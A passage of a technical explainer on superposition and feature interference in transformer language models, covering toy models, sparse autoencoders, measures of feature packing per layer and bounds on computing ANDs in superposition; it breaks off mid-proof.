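# Feature interference and superposition during computation across transformer layers

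## How features share an activation and why they interfere

Superposition means that a neural network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property the network represents, such as whether a passage is in French. Because the features have to share dimensions, reading one also picks up a little of the others, which is called interference. Interference limits what researchers can learn about a language model from its internal numbers. It also affects the model's own computation, because every layer works from the same shared numbers.

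Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The model's layers update these vectors one after another, and the model predicts the next token from the result. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. It has d dimensions, where d ranges from hundreds in a small model to tens of thousands in some large ones.

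Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention carries information from one token's vector to another's. The MLP then works on each token separately. It takes many weighted sums of the vector's entries, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and combines the results into a new vector. Each sum, together with its nonlinear function, is called a neuron. The original transformer used the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

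Neither part overwrites the activation. Each one adds its output to what was already there, so that after any layer

activation = initial token vector + all attention outputs so far + all MLP outputs so far.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. (Real models also rescale the activation before each part reads it, which the formula leaves out.) Whatever a layer writes stays in the sum unless a later layer writes its negative. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions a hundred to one. The sum also doesn't keep its terms separate, so layer 30 of a standard transformer receives only the total. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a newer design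 that keeps the earlier outputs in a list, from which later layers can draw selectively.

### Features as directions

The simplest account of what the total contains is that each feature has its own direction in the d-dimensional space, and that the activation is a weighted sum of those directions:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₘwₘ + r.

Here h is the activation, m is the number of features, wᵢ is the direction of feature i (with length 1), and fᵢ is its strength on this input, which is zero if the feature is absent. The remainder r is the part of the activation that the listed features don't account for. Researchers call this account the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats it as a useful approximation, not a law. Adding a single direction to an activation often changes a model's behaviour in the expected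 way, but some concepts lie along curves or span several dimensions.

To read feature i, take the inner product of the activation with wᵢ, which measures how far h extends in that direction. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, split the result into three parts. With the feature's own direction as the readout direction, they are

wᵢ·h = fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ fⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ) + wᵢ·r.

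The first term is the signal. The second is the cross-talk, or interference, to which every other feature contributes its strength times the overlap between its direction and wᵢ. The third comes from the remainder. Two directions at right angles have zero overlap and so cause no cross-talk, but a d-dimensional space can hold only d directions that are all at right angles to one another. With more than d features, some overlaps must be nonzero.

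The formula applies whether a researcher or a neuron computes the weighted sum of the activation's entries. If a neuron's weights point along wᵢ, its input includes the cross-talk.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. Superposition can cause this, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, one per neuron. If we rotate the feature directions by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) therefore defines superposition by feature directions rather than neurons. Each feature's direction must overlap with another's, and a single decoder must still recover every feature to within a stated error. The distinction matters most in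 the residual stream, where the individual axes have no special status. If we rotated the stream and every matrix that touches it to match, the model would compute the same thing.

Finding many polysemantic neurons doesn't establish superposition. Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that such neurons can arise even in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own. Barez and colleagues write that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, though a widely used one.

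### Two small examples

Shi and colleagues work through two cases small enough to check by hand. In the first, two features share one dimension. Each feature is independently on (strength 1) with probability p and off otherwise, and the activation is the single number h = f₁ − f₂. The features' directions are +1 and −1, so they overlap as much as two directions can.

Read the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). If neither is on, or just one, both readings are exactly right. If both are on they cancel, h is 0, and both read as off. This happens with probability p², so the mean squared error on each feature is p². The variance of an on-off feature is p(1 − p). The usual score, R², is the share of a feature's variance that the reading accounts for, and here it comes to

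R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

That is 0.89 when p is 0.1 and 0.99 when p is 0.01. As the features become rare, recovery becomes nearly perfect.

A linear readout does far worse. The best linear prediction of f₁ from h is p + h/2, with a slope of ½ because each feature supplies half of the variance of h. When the second feature is active alone, the prediction for the first drops by ½ although the first has not changed. Making the features rarer makes these errors rarer, but it shrinks the variance of f₁ at the same rate, so R² is ½ for every p. A feature can therefore be almost perfectly recoverable from h even when a linear readout scores poorly.

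Is sharing better than giving the dimension to one feature and dropping the other? Sharing costs a total error of 2p². Dropping a feature and always reading it as off costs p, so sharing wins whenever p is below ½. (A fairer opponent would guess the dropped feature's average, which lowers the crossover to ⅓.)

The second example puts three directions in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, so every pair has an inner product of −½. Strengths are never negative, and the readout is again the inner product followed by a ReLU.

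| Features on, at strength 1 | Inner products with w₁, w₂, w₃ | After the ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First only | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature on, all the cross-talk is negative, so the ReLU removes it and recovery is exact at any strength. With two on at strength 1, the readout picks out the right pair but at half strength. The error comes from the readout, because the activation still holds enough information for a different decoder to recover the correct values. Subtracting the lowest of the three inner products from all three and multiplying by ⅔ gives 1, 1, 0. With all three equally on, the directions sum to zero, so no decoder can distinguish this activation from the one with nothing on.

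When five feature directions form a regular pentagon in a plane, neighbours are 72 degrees apart and have a positive overlap of 0.31. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates that when two neighbouring features are both on, the readout for each is 1.31 instead of 1. When only one is on, its neighbours read 0.31 instead of 0, and a ReLU does not remove this error because it is positive. Subtracting 0.31 from every readout before the ReLU would bring the neighbours to 0, but it would also lower the active feature's readout to 0.69.

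### How much overlap is unavoidable

Could a clever arrangement in a high-dimensional space make the overlaps negligible? The Welch bound limits how far this can go. Put every inner product wᵢ·wⱼ into an m-by-m table. The diagonal entries are all 1 and add up to m. Because the directions lie in d dimensions, the table has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, and these also add up to m. Their squares have the smallest possible sum when all d are equal, which makes that sum at least m²/d. But the sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all the squared entries in the table. Take away m for the diagonal, divide by the m(m − 1) entries that remain, and the average squared overlap is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)). The largest overlap can't be smaller than the square root of the average, so

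largest |wᵢ·wⱼ| ≥ √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))).

For three directions in a plane, the bound is ½, and three directions 120 degrees apart meet it exactly. When m is much larger than d, the bound is close to 1/√d.

Randomly chosen directions do about as well on average. Svozil (2025) gives a short argument for this in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*. In d dimensions, the squared coordinates of a random unit vector sum to 1 and have equal expected values, so each expected value is 1/d and the typical overlap with any fixed direction is 1/√d. A model with far more features than dimensions, all of equal length, can therefore barely lower its average overlap below the random level, but it can change how the overlap is distributed among pairs of features.

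A single overlap of 1/√d is small when d is in the thousands, and the number of directions whose overlaps stay within any fixed tolerance grows exponentially with d. Interference becomes a problem when many small overlaps add together. Suppose k features are active at once, each at strength 1, on random directions. The overlaps are as often positive as negative, so they partly cancel and their variances add. An active feature's reading includes cross-talk from the other k − 1 active features, with a standard deviation of √((k − 1)/d). An inactive feature's reading includes cross-talk from all k, with a standard deviation of √(k/d). *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives the full distribution for Gaussian random directions. Readings of inactive features scatter around 0 and readings of active ones around 1, both with a spread close to √(k/d).

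With d = 4,096 and k = 100, the noise averages 10/64, or about 0.16, when the feature directions are random. If the 99 other active features all overlapped with the feature of interest by the typical 1/64 and with the same sign, the cross-talk would be about 1.5, larger than the signal.

### Why rare features can afford to overlap

How much 0.16 matters depends on how the reading is used. With 100,000 features in those 4,096 dimensions and 100 of them active at any time, a given feature is on for one input in a thousand, so its variance is about 0.001. The interference has a variance of about 0.024 whether the feature is on or off, so over all inputs the raw linear reading is mostly noise. The linear score stuck at ½ in the one-dimensional example for the same reason.

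But the values for inactive and active features, 0 and 1, are more than six standard deviations of the noise apart. A threshold at one half would suppress all but about 70 of the 99,900 inactive features and would hardly ever miss an active one. This takes both sparsity and the nonlinearity. Sparsity keeps the noise low by keeping k, the number of features active at once, small. The nonlinearity then removes most of the noise from the inactive features, where it does the most damage because they are the great majority. Seventy false positives may still be too many, and eliminating them across a whole family of decisions takes more dimensions, which matters once a layer computes new features from the stored ones.

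The idea that networks exploit this trade is older than the evidence for it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, credit earlier papers with the speculation and set out to give the first unambiguous demonstration. Their model does nothing but compress and restore. An input x has m entries, each standing for a feature, and each is zero with a set probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W squeezes x into d dimensions, h = Wx. The same matrix, transposed, expands it again, with a bias b and a ReLU at the end:

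x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error between x′ and x, weighting some features more than others. The columns of W are the feature directions, so their arrangement after training is directly visible.

When there are 20 features and 5 dimensions, and every feature is always present in the input, the model represents the five most important features in one dimension each and does not represent the rest. A model without the ReLU does this at every level of sparsity, but a model with it represents more features as the inputs become sparser. The less important features start sharing dimensions first, in opposite pairs like the +1 and −1 above, and at high sparsity all features share dimensions. Five features in two dimensions go through the same stages: two are represented at right angles when the inputs are dense, four in opposite pairs when each feature is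 absent 80% of the time, and all five in a pentagon when each is absent 90% of the time.

Elhage and colleagues explain the difference by writing the error as two competing terms. For the linear version it is roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The first term falls as the model represents more features. The second is the interference, and in the linear version it always outweighs the gain from squeezing in one feature more than there are dimensions. Now add the ReLU and consider inputs with a single feature fully on, the case that dominates among nonempty inputs when features are very rare. The second term becomes

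Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ + bⱼ)².

A negative overlap causes no error because the ReLU sets negative outputs to zero, which is why opposite pairs appear first. A small positive overlap also causes no error if the bias is negative enough to cancel it, as in the pentagon, but that bias also lowers the output for the active feature.

This model only has to reconstruct its input, and its features are independent by design. It therefore shows that ordinary training can produce superposition, but not how much superposition a language model contains. Elhage and colleagues themselves found it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks."

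The assumption of independence matters a good deal. Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of model on Wikipedia text. The features were the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding words like "the" and "of", and each input recorded which of them occurred in a passage. Words that tend to occur together ended up with directions that point partly the same way. "December" therefore adds to the reading for "Christmas", and because the two often appear together, the cross-talk is usually right. In the extreme case, where the strengths of all m features vary in only d independent ways, a linear readout can recover them all exactly, and the cross-talk (measured from the averages) is proportional to the signal.

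Models with few dimensions and models whose training penalised large weights relied on this most. They still needed the ReLU to remove false alarms. Words with related meanings formed clusters, and the twelve months formed a circle. Other researchers had already found this circular pattern in language models, and the idea that features keep as far apart as possible does not explain it. √(k/d) is therefore a benchmark for an arrangement without structure. The interference in a trained model may be smaller or larger, and some of it may be useful.

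### Three tools for reading features

Researchers can read the feature directions straight from the matrix W in a toy model, but in a language model they have to find them first. Three tools for finding them recur in the research on interference.

A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, plus a constant. A researcher trains the weights on labelled examples to predict one named property. Training can tilt the probe away from other features that would interfere with the prediction, so it may not point along the feature's own direction.

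A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions without labels and rebuilds each activation from only a few of them. The dictionary usually has several times as many directions as the activation has dimensions. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty on the total strength of the directions used. Researchers hope that these directions will match the model's features.

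*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a transcoder as a replacement for an MLP. It is a much wider MLP, with most neurons inactive on any one input, trained to reproduce the original MLP's output from the same input. Unlike an SAE, which breaks down the activation at one point, a transcoder breaks down the layer's computation.

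## Measuring how densely features are packed at each layer

Researchers choose the features in a toy model, so they can easily count how many fit into d dimensions. Shi and colleagues define the packing degree as the largest number of overlapping features that a decoder of a given type can recover to within a fixed error, divided by d. The packing degree therefore depends on the type of decoder. If a feature counts as recovered when the readout explains more than half of its variance, the two rare features that shared one dimension in the earlier example have a packing degree of 2 with a ReLU readout and 0 with a linear one.

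Researchers can't compute this number for a language model because they don't have a list of its true features. Instead, they have estimated feature counts from sparse autoencoders and measured overlaps directly at the model's output, where each direction has a label.

### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, start from an SAE trained on one layer's activations and proceed as follows:

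1. Run many text samples through the model and record how strongly each dictionary entry responds to each token.
2. Add up each entry's responses and divide by the total for all entries. This gives the entry's share, pᵢ.
3. Compute the entropy of the shares, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.
4. Take F = e^H as the number of effective features, and divide it by d.

F is the number of equally active entries that would have the same entropy as the actual distribution. Four entries with equal shares give F = 4, while shares of ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛ give 3.4. If one entry has 97% of the total and the other three have 1% each, F is 1.2. Entries that are rarely or weakly active add little to F, so the researcher doesn't have to pick a cutoff for which ones count.

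Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, and they define superposition as F/d above 1. If F is greater than d, more than d dictionary entries are in use, so some of their directions must overlap. But a value below 1 doesn't rule out overlap, because the calculation doesn't use the directions. Bereska and colleagues give the example of a network with 1,000 interpretable features but only 50 effective ones, because most are rarely active. In a layer with 100 dimensions, many of those 1,000 features would have to overlap, yet F/d would be 0.5. The measure gives the least weight to rare features, which interfere least when they share dimensions.

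To check the method, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 of Elhage and colleagues' toy models, each representing 20 features in 5 dimensions, with sparsity ranging from almost none to almost total. They computed a reference value for the packing from each model's weights, then trained a 40-entry SAE on its activations and estimated the packing from the SAE alone. The estimates and reference values had a correlation of 0.94. An older measure based on the size of the weights failed this test, giving values of 0.1 to 0.7 where the reference ran from 1 to 4. The high correlation shows that the method ranks models correctly by how packed they are, but not that its counts are accurate, because doubling every count would leave the correlation unchanged.

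Another test used small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. The measure gave about 12 effective features for reversal and 10 for sorting. When Bereska and colleagues compressed the reversal model from its original 45 dimensions, F/d rose from about 0.3 to 1. Compressing it further made the model fail instead of pushing the ratio above 1. They had hoped these models would cover a range of superposition levels. They suggest that such tasks probably lack the sparsity superposition needs, because the same features are active on most inputs.

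### Layer by layer in Pythia-70M

Bereska and colleagues then applied the measure to Pythia-70M, a small open language model with six layers and 512 dimensions. Using 20,000 text samples and existing SAEs with 32,768 entries each, they measured the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer. The number of effective features was highest in the MLP outputs, lower in the residual stream and lowest in attention. It rose in the early layers, fell through the middle ones, and rose again before a final drop.

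The peak was at the output of MLP 1, which is the second MLP if numbering starts at 0. About 21,000 dictionary entries were active there at least once. The paper gives the effective count as 5,600 in the main text (11 per dimension) but 10,000 in a figure caption (about 20 per dimension). Both are far above 1 per dimension, but the discrepancy is a reason not to quote a precise packing density for this layer.

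A more basic reason is that the count depends on how the SAE divides activations into features. F goes up if the SAE splits one feature into five entries, and goes down if it merges or misses features. F can never exceed the size of the dictionary. Bereska and colleagues tested the effect of dictionary size on small networks with 64 neurons. When the SAE's sparsity penalty was strong enough, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a weak penalty it kept growing at every size they tried, and with a very strong one the features disappeared. They therefore recommend comparing only counts made with the same SAE settings and not treating any count as a literal number of features. Comparisons between layers also need some caution, since each layer has its own SAE and one may split features more finely than another.

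*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports the intrinsic dimension of SAE features layer by layer, which is roughly the number of independent directions they spread over. For features that respond to many different tokens, it rises from 118 in the first layer of GPT-2 Small to 398 in a middle layer and 422 in the last. In Gemma-2-2B, it rises from 180 to 499 to 512. For features tied to a single token, it falls between the first and last layers, from 60 to 31 in GPT-2 Small and from 107 to 42 in Gemma-2-2B. These figures describe how much of the space each type of feature occupies, not the number of features per dimension, so they neither confirm nor contradict the early peak in Pythia-70M.

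### Overlap among token directions at the output

At the end of a language model, a matrix called the language-model head turns the last activation into a score for every possible next token. Each token's score is the inner product of the activation with that token's row of the matrix, so the rows are readout directions with known labels. There are typically more than 50,000 rows in far fewer dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles to each other.

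Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured the overlaps in four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. They scaled every row to length 1, computed the inner product of every pair and averaged the squares. Before scaling, no row had a length close to zero, so the models had not dropped any tokens to make room for others.

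When directions greatly outnumber dimensions, the average squared overlap is about 1/d both at the Welch bound and for random directions. The measured averages roughly followed 1/d across the four families, though Liu and colleagues call the data "quite noisy" and did not fit a line to them. Because random directions would give the same result, this match doesn't show that training spaced the tokens out better than chance.

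The exponent that Liu and colleagues did fit, 0.91 ± 0.04, describes how the models' prediction loss falls with width. The link to overlap goes through a simple argument. If only feature j is active and the loss is a squared error, the cross-talk on feature i adds (wᵢ·wⱼ)², which averages about 1/d. Liu and colleagues argue that the loss used to train language models behaves in the same way when overlaps are small. They fitted

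loss = C/d^α + L₀,

with the same C and α for all models, and a separate constant L₀ for each combination of model family and test dataset. (The constant is needed because no model can predict text perfectly, however wide it is.) The predicted α is 1. The fit gave 0.91, and published results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models imply 0.88 ± 0.06.

The 1/d law also held in toy models with 10,240 features, as long as every feature had a direction. The fitted exponents were between 0.89 and 1.01 for three very different distributions of feature frequency. When the toy models represented only the most frequent features, the law no longer held, and the loss depended mainly on how common the missing features were.

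In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) worked out when a toy model with equally important features leaves some of them out. This happens below a critical width proportional to k·log(m/k), where m is the number of features and k is the average number active. In this range, some features have no direction and extra width reduces the loss only slowly. Once the width d exceeds the critical value, every feature has a direction and the loss falls as 1/d. The number of represented features per dimension peaks near the critical width, because further dimensions only spread the same features out. A layer can therefore have a low packing density because it has plenty of room, even if it represents many features.

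Interference at the output would produce an exponent near 1, but wider models in these families also tend to have more layers. Liu and colleagues expect processing in those layers to contribute to the loss as well, and they can't separate the two contributions. Shi and colleagues likewise note that measurements of the head don't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. The overlap measurement describes the output layer, and the intermediate layers have no matrix with one labelled row per feature.

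### When overlap helps

Prieto and colleagues' bag-of-words experiment shows why it can be wrong to treat all overlap as a source of error, as the 1/d argument does. They trained the Elhage model on the words in 1.6 million Wikipedia passages and tested it on 180,000. Each passage covered 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs.

Because the true features are known, Prieto and colleagues could compare how well the model reads a word in a real passage and alone. The model could barely reconstruct "Beatles" alone, but in real passages the reading explained more than half of the word's variance. The other words improved the reading in 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles". Context also helped in 81% of the passages containing "Christmas", which alone gave a reading of 0.2 where the correct value was 1. If interference were only noise, the model would have read both words best when they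 appeared alone.

The negative bias that prevents false alarms when related words appear without "Christmas" also lowers the reading when "Christmas" appears in an unusual context.

Training favours this arrangement partly because it needs smaller weights. If each of m words had its own direction of length about 1, the squared lengths would add up to about m. The best linear solution keeps only the d directions along which the word data vary most, and its squared lengths add up to d. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the first total is about 50 times the second, so a penalty on large weights pushes the model towards sharing directions. The linear solution works well only if most of the variation in the data lies along a few directions.

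Prieto and colleagues saw the model switch between the two strategies in a smaller test with 12 artificial features, correlated in a ring like the months of the year. With fewer than 6 dimensions, the ReLU model arranged the features in a circle, as a linear model would. With 6 to 10 dimensions, it placed them in opposite pairs, and the ReLU removed the negative interference.

An 800-dimensional model trained on Wikipedia also used both strategies. Prieto and colleagues counted a word as recovered if a readout explained at least half of its variance. A linear readout recovered the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear one. In the circle of months, "Christmas" and "summer" lie near the months they occur with. The twelve months' contributions to the "Christmas" readout nearly cancel, so a passage that mentions every month doesn't trigger it. As the number of dimensions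 grows, the months move towards right angles to one another, while the rarer Roman numerals are still arranged in order.

A model can arrange words sensibly without representing each one accurately. Words with less than 30% of their variance recovered still formed clusters by meaning. Circles can also appear without any correlation in the data. This happened when Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, because the network computes with sines and cosines, which trace out a circle when plotted.

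The bag-of-words model is much simpler than a language model, but there is some evidence of useful overlap in language models too. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a fairly small set of semantic features with human ratings and finds meaningful overlap between related features.

### Why average overlap does not measure harm

Researchers often summarise interference by the average cosine similarity between feature directions, which for directions of length 1 is the average size of their inner products. This average hides the closest pairs. For example, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) is a benchmark with 16,384 artificial features in 768 dimensions. Random directions in that space typically overlap by about 0.04, but a direction and its closest neighbour overlap by about 0.15 on average.

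A larger problem is that cosine similarity takes no account of when the features are active. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define the effective interference between two features as

overlap × share of inputs on which both are active × average product of their strengths on those inputs.

Two features that are never active together have zero effective interference, however much their directions overlap. Costa and Tolooshams trained several types of SAE on activations from Pythia-160M and found that the more constrained designs reduced overlap specifically among features that were active together. Averaging overlap over all pairs in the dictionary can easily obscure such a change.

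The average size of the overlaps also leaves out their signs. In the earlier example with 100 active features, overlaps of the same typical size could largely cancel or add up to more than the signal, depending on their signs.

Costa and Tolooshams warn that the sign of effective interference alone doesn't show whether an overlap makes the reconstruction better or worse. For example, the overlap between "December" and "Christmas" improves the reading when both words are present but pushes it in the wrong direction when only "December" is. Finding out which effect is larger requires comparing readings with and without the interference on real inputs, as Prieto and colleagues did for "Beatles".

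## A single layer that computes on overlapping features

A layer that only stores features has to keep them readable by later layers. A layer that computes must produce something new, such as whether two stored features are both on, and a linear readout can't compute that accurately even without interference. For two features x₁ and x₂ that are each 0 or 1, their AND is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. The best weighted sum is (x₁ + x₂)/2 − ¼, which gives −¼ with neither on, ¼ with one on and ¾ with both on, so it is off by ¼ in every case. No other weighted sum plus a constant has a smaller maximum error, because its values for "both on" and "neither on" must add up to the same total as its values for the two "one on" cases. For AND those totals are 1 and 0, so the four errors must make up a difference of 1, and at least one of them must be ¼ or larger.

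For a single pair, thresholding the linear approximation at ½ still gives the right answer. The approximation fails when a later neuron needs a sum of ANDs, such as x₁ AND x₂ plus x₃ AND x₄. Adding the two linear approximations gives (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 1)/2, which doesn't depend on how the features are paired. It equals ½ both when only features 1 and 2 are on and when only features 1 and 3 are on, although the correct values are 1 and 0. Computing the ANDs therefore takes nonlinear neurons, and the number needed depends on how much the features can share them.

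### The absolute-value network

Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute value of each of its inputs. The inputs are like those of their storage model, but the nonzero values range from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. The network computes h = ReLU(W₁x) and then y = ReLU(W₂h + b), and training adjusts the two matrices separately. Because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), two neurons per feature can compute the absolute value exactly, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. A network with three features and six neurons learned this solution.

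If each feature has its own pair of neurons, 40 neurons can serve only 20 of the 100 features. When the features were nonzero at least 30% of the time, each neuron served a single feature. When they were nonzero 10% of the time, a few neurons served more than one, and at 0.1% every neuron served many.

In one network with only a little sharing, Elhage and colleagues traced how the shared neurons work. One neuron has input weights of 2 and −½ on two features, and output weights of ½ and 2 on the corresponding outputs:

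- If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the neuron's value is 2. It adds 1 to the first output, which is correct, and 4 to the second, which should be 0.
- If x₁ is 0 and x₂ is −1, the neuron's value is ½. It adds 1 to the second output, which is correct, and only ¼ to the first.

The final ReLU would let the unwanted 4 through, so a second neuron lowers the second output whenever x₁ is positive. Suppose this neuron computes ReLU(x₁) and has an output weight of −5 (an invented figure). The second output then totals 4 − 5 = −1, which the final ReLU turns into 0. The second neuron has converted positive interference into negative interference, which the ReLU removes.

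With input weights of 1 and −1 and output weights of 1, each feature would add its full strength to the other's output. The unequal weights instead concentrate the interference in one direction, where a single inhibiting neuron can suppress it. The drawback appears when both features are active, which rarely happens if the features are sparse. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, for example, the shared neuron's value is 2.5, so the second output is 5 − 5 = 0 instead of 1.

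Elhage and colleagues found two such pairs of neurons and could not fully explain a few remaining weights. The task is also easy in one respect. Each output depends on a single input, so the network shares neurons between features but never combines two features into a third.

### Building the universal AND

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) chose a task they call the universal AND, which combines features. The inputs are m on-off features, at most k of which are on at once, and the layer must make the AND of every pair readable. The obvious design gives each pair its own neuron, which computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). This requires m(m − 1)/2 neurons, or 4,950 for 100 features.

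Their design shares neurons between pairs:

1. Connect each neuron to each feature at random, with weight 1 with probability p and weight 0 otherwise.
2. Give every neuron a bias of −1 and a ReLU. A neuron's value is then the number of its features that are on, minus 1, and never below zero. It fires only when at least two are on.
3. To read the AND of a pair, average the values of all the neurons that connect to both features.

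Suppose four neurons connect to both feature 1 and feature 2. Each also connects to one other feature: neuron A to feature 3, B to feature 4, C to feature 5 and D to feature 6.

| Features on | Values of A, B, C, D | Reading of "1 AND 2" | Correct value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | ¼ | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1¼ | 1 |
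| 1, 3 and 4 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | ½ | 0 |

In the second row, neuron A fires because features 1 and 3 are both on. This is correct for the pair 1 and 3, which also uses neuron A, but it falsely contributes ¼ to the pair 1 and 2. A threshold at ½ would remove this error. In the last row, two false contributions add up to ½, which reaches the threshold, so it can no longer reliably remove them.

The value of p must be small enough to keep interference low but large enough for pairs of features to share neurons. A pair shares about dp² of the d neurons, and a fraction p of those also connect to any given third feature. If one member of the pair is on together with k − 1 other features, the false reading averages (k − 1)p. If neither member is on, a shared neuron needs two outside features before it fires, so the false reading is of order p². But if p falls below about 1/√d, the typical pair shares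 no neurons, so there are none to average over.

Hänni and colleagues set p = log²m/√d. Each pair of features then shares about log⁴m neurons, which is enough to keep the averages close to their expected values for all pairs at once, while the interference still shrinks as d grows. They prove that for fixed k and large m, a layer of this type computes every AND to within ε on every input with at most k active features. The layer needs on the order of log⁸m/ε² neurons, compared with roughly m²/2 for the obvious design.

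### What the formula gives at practical sizes

The formula describes growth as m tends to infinity, and it is nearly useless at the sizes of real layers. Shi and colleagues point out that for a million features, log⁸m is about 25 billion with logarithms to base 2. An error of 0.1 multiplies this by 100, giving 2.5 trillion neurons, while one neuron per pair of features would take only half a trillion. With natural logarithms, log⁸m is 1.3 billion. The theorem doesn't fix the constant in front, so it doesn't determine which figure is closer to the truth.

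With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, the prescribed p is 0.67 using natural logarithms and 1.4 using base 2, which is too large to be a probability. If a designer instead set p to 0.1, a typical pair of features would share ten neurons. If one feature in the pair and two outside it were on, the false reading would average 0.2 with a standard deviation of about 0.13, so it would stay below a threshold of ½ for most pairs but not all.

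Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks of this size with three features active at a time. The trained networks used a dense circuit, in which every neuron contributes to every output, rather than the sparse design. Newgas estimates that the readout variance falls as 1/d in the dense circuit. The corresponding formula for the sparse design falls only as 1/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors, because each readout averages so few neurons. The theorem shows that a layer can compute far more ANDs than it has neurons, but not how many a layer of a given width computes in practice.

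### When the inputs overlap too

In this design, each feature has its own input. Inside a transformer, the inputs would already be in superposition. A neuron can still connect to a feature by reading along that feature's direction, so its weight vector becomes the sum of the directions of all the features on its list. Each reading then also picks up interference from other features.

If feature directions are random and k features are on, each reading has noise with a variance of about k/d. A neuron adds up about mp readings, so the noise in its input has a variance of about mpk/d, or mk/d^1.5 since p is roughly 1/√d. This variance has to stay well below 1, or neurons will fire when they shouldn't, so d must grow roughly as m^(2/3).

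Hänni and colleagues give this figure in their abstract, up to powers of log m. Their theorem for superposed inputs gives a lower figure, √m/ε², also up to powers of log m. The two are compatible if some arrangements of feature directions do better than random ones, since they claim only that a suitable arrangement exists. With either figure, superposed inputs raise the required width from a power of log m to a power of m.

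These figures combine the width of the vector that stores the inputs with the number of neurons that compute on it. Li and colleagues study only how wide the vector must be. They give every AND its own neuron, which adds the readings of its two features and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold. Without interference the sum is 0, 1 or 2, so the natural threshold is 3/2, and noise of more than ½ can cause a mistake.

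For random directions and a random set of active features, whether all the ANDs are correct changes sharply at a critical width. When m is vastly larger than k, they are very likely to all be correct once d exceeds 8k log m. Raising the threshold from 3/2 to nearly 2 lowers this critical width to 2k log m. The higher threshold helps because inactive features far outnumber active ones and so produce the largest stray readings, which must now be larger to cause an error.

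Both figures double if the expected number of wrong ANDs must approach zero, rather than there just probably being none. One unusually large reading of an active feature can spoil its AND with many inactive features at once. A rare bad draw therefore produces many errors, which raises the average even if nearly all draws are perfect.

These limits are also inaccurate at ordinary sizes. In the earlier example with 100,000 features, 100 of them on and 4,096 dimensions, about 70 inactive features exceeded a threshold of one half. The formula 2k log m suggests a width of only 2,300 for getting all five billion ANDs right, but the finite-size version that Li and colleagues use puts the transition near 12,600 dimensions with the better threshold and near 17,400 with the threshold at 3/2. If an adversary who knows the directions can choose which features are on, the required width grows as k² log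 m instead of k log m.

### Why computing costs more than storing

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that for certain families of tasks, computing on features takes exponentially more dimensions than storing them. The number of directions that overlap only slightly grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so if only a few features are on at once, about log m′ dimensions are enough to record which of m′ features are on.

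For computing, they consider a list of m′ ANDs, each of a chosen pair of inputs, with a numbered output for each. A single network design has to be able to produce any such list, and its parameters determine which one it produces. This requirement leads to a lower bound by counting:

1. Fix the m′ pairs but leave their order open. There are m′! possible orders, and each is a different function, because output number 1 has to report a different AND.
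2. Different functions need different parameter settings. With b bits of parameters there are 2^b settings, so b must be at least log₂(m′!), which is roughly m′ log m′.
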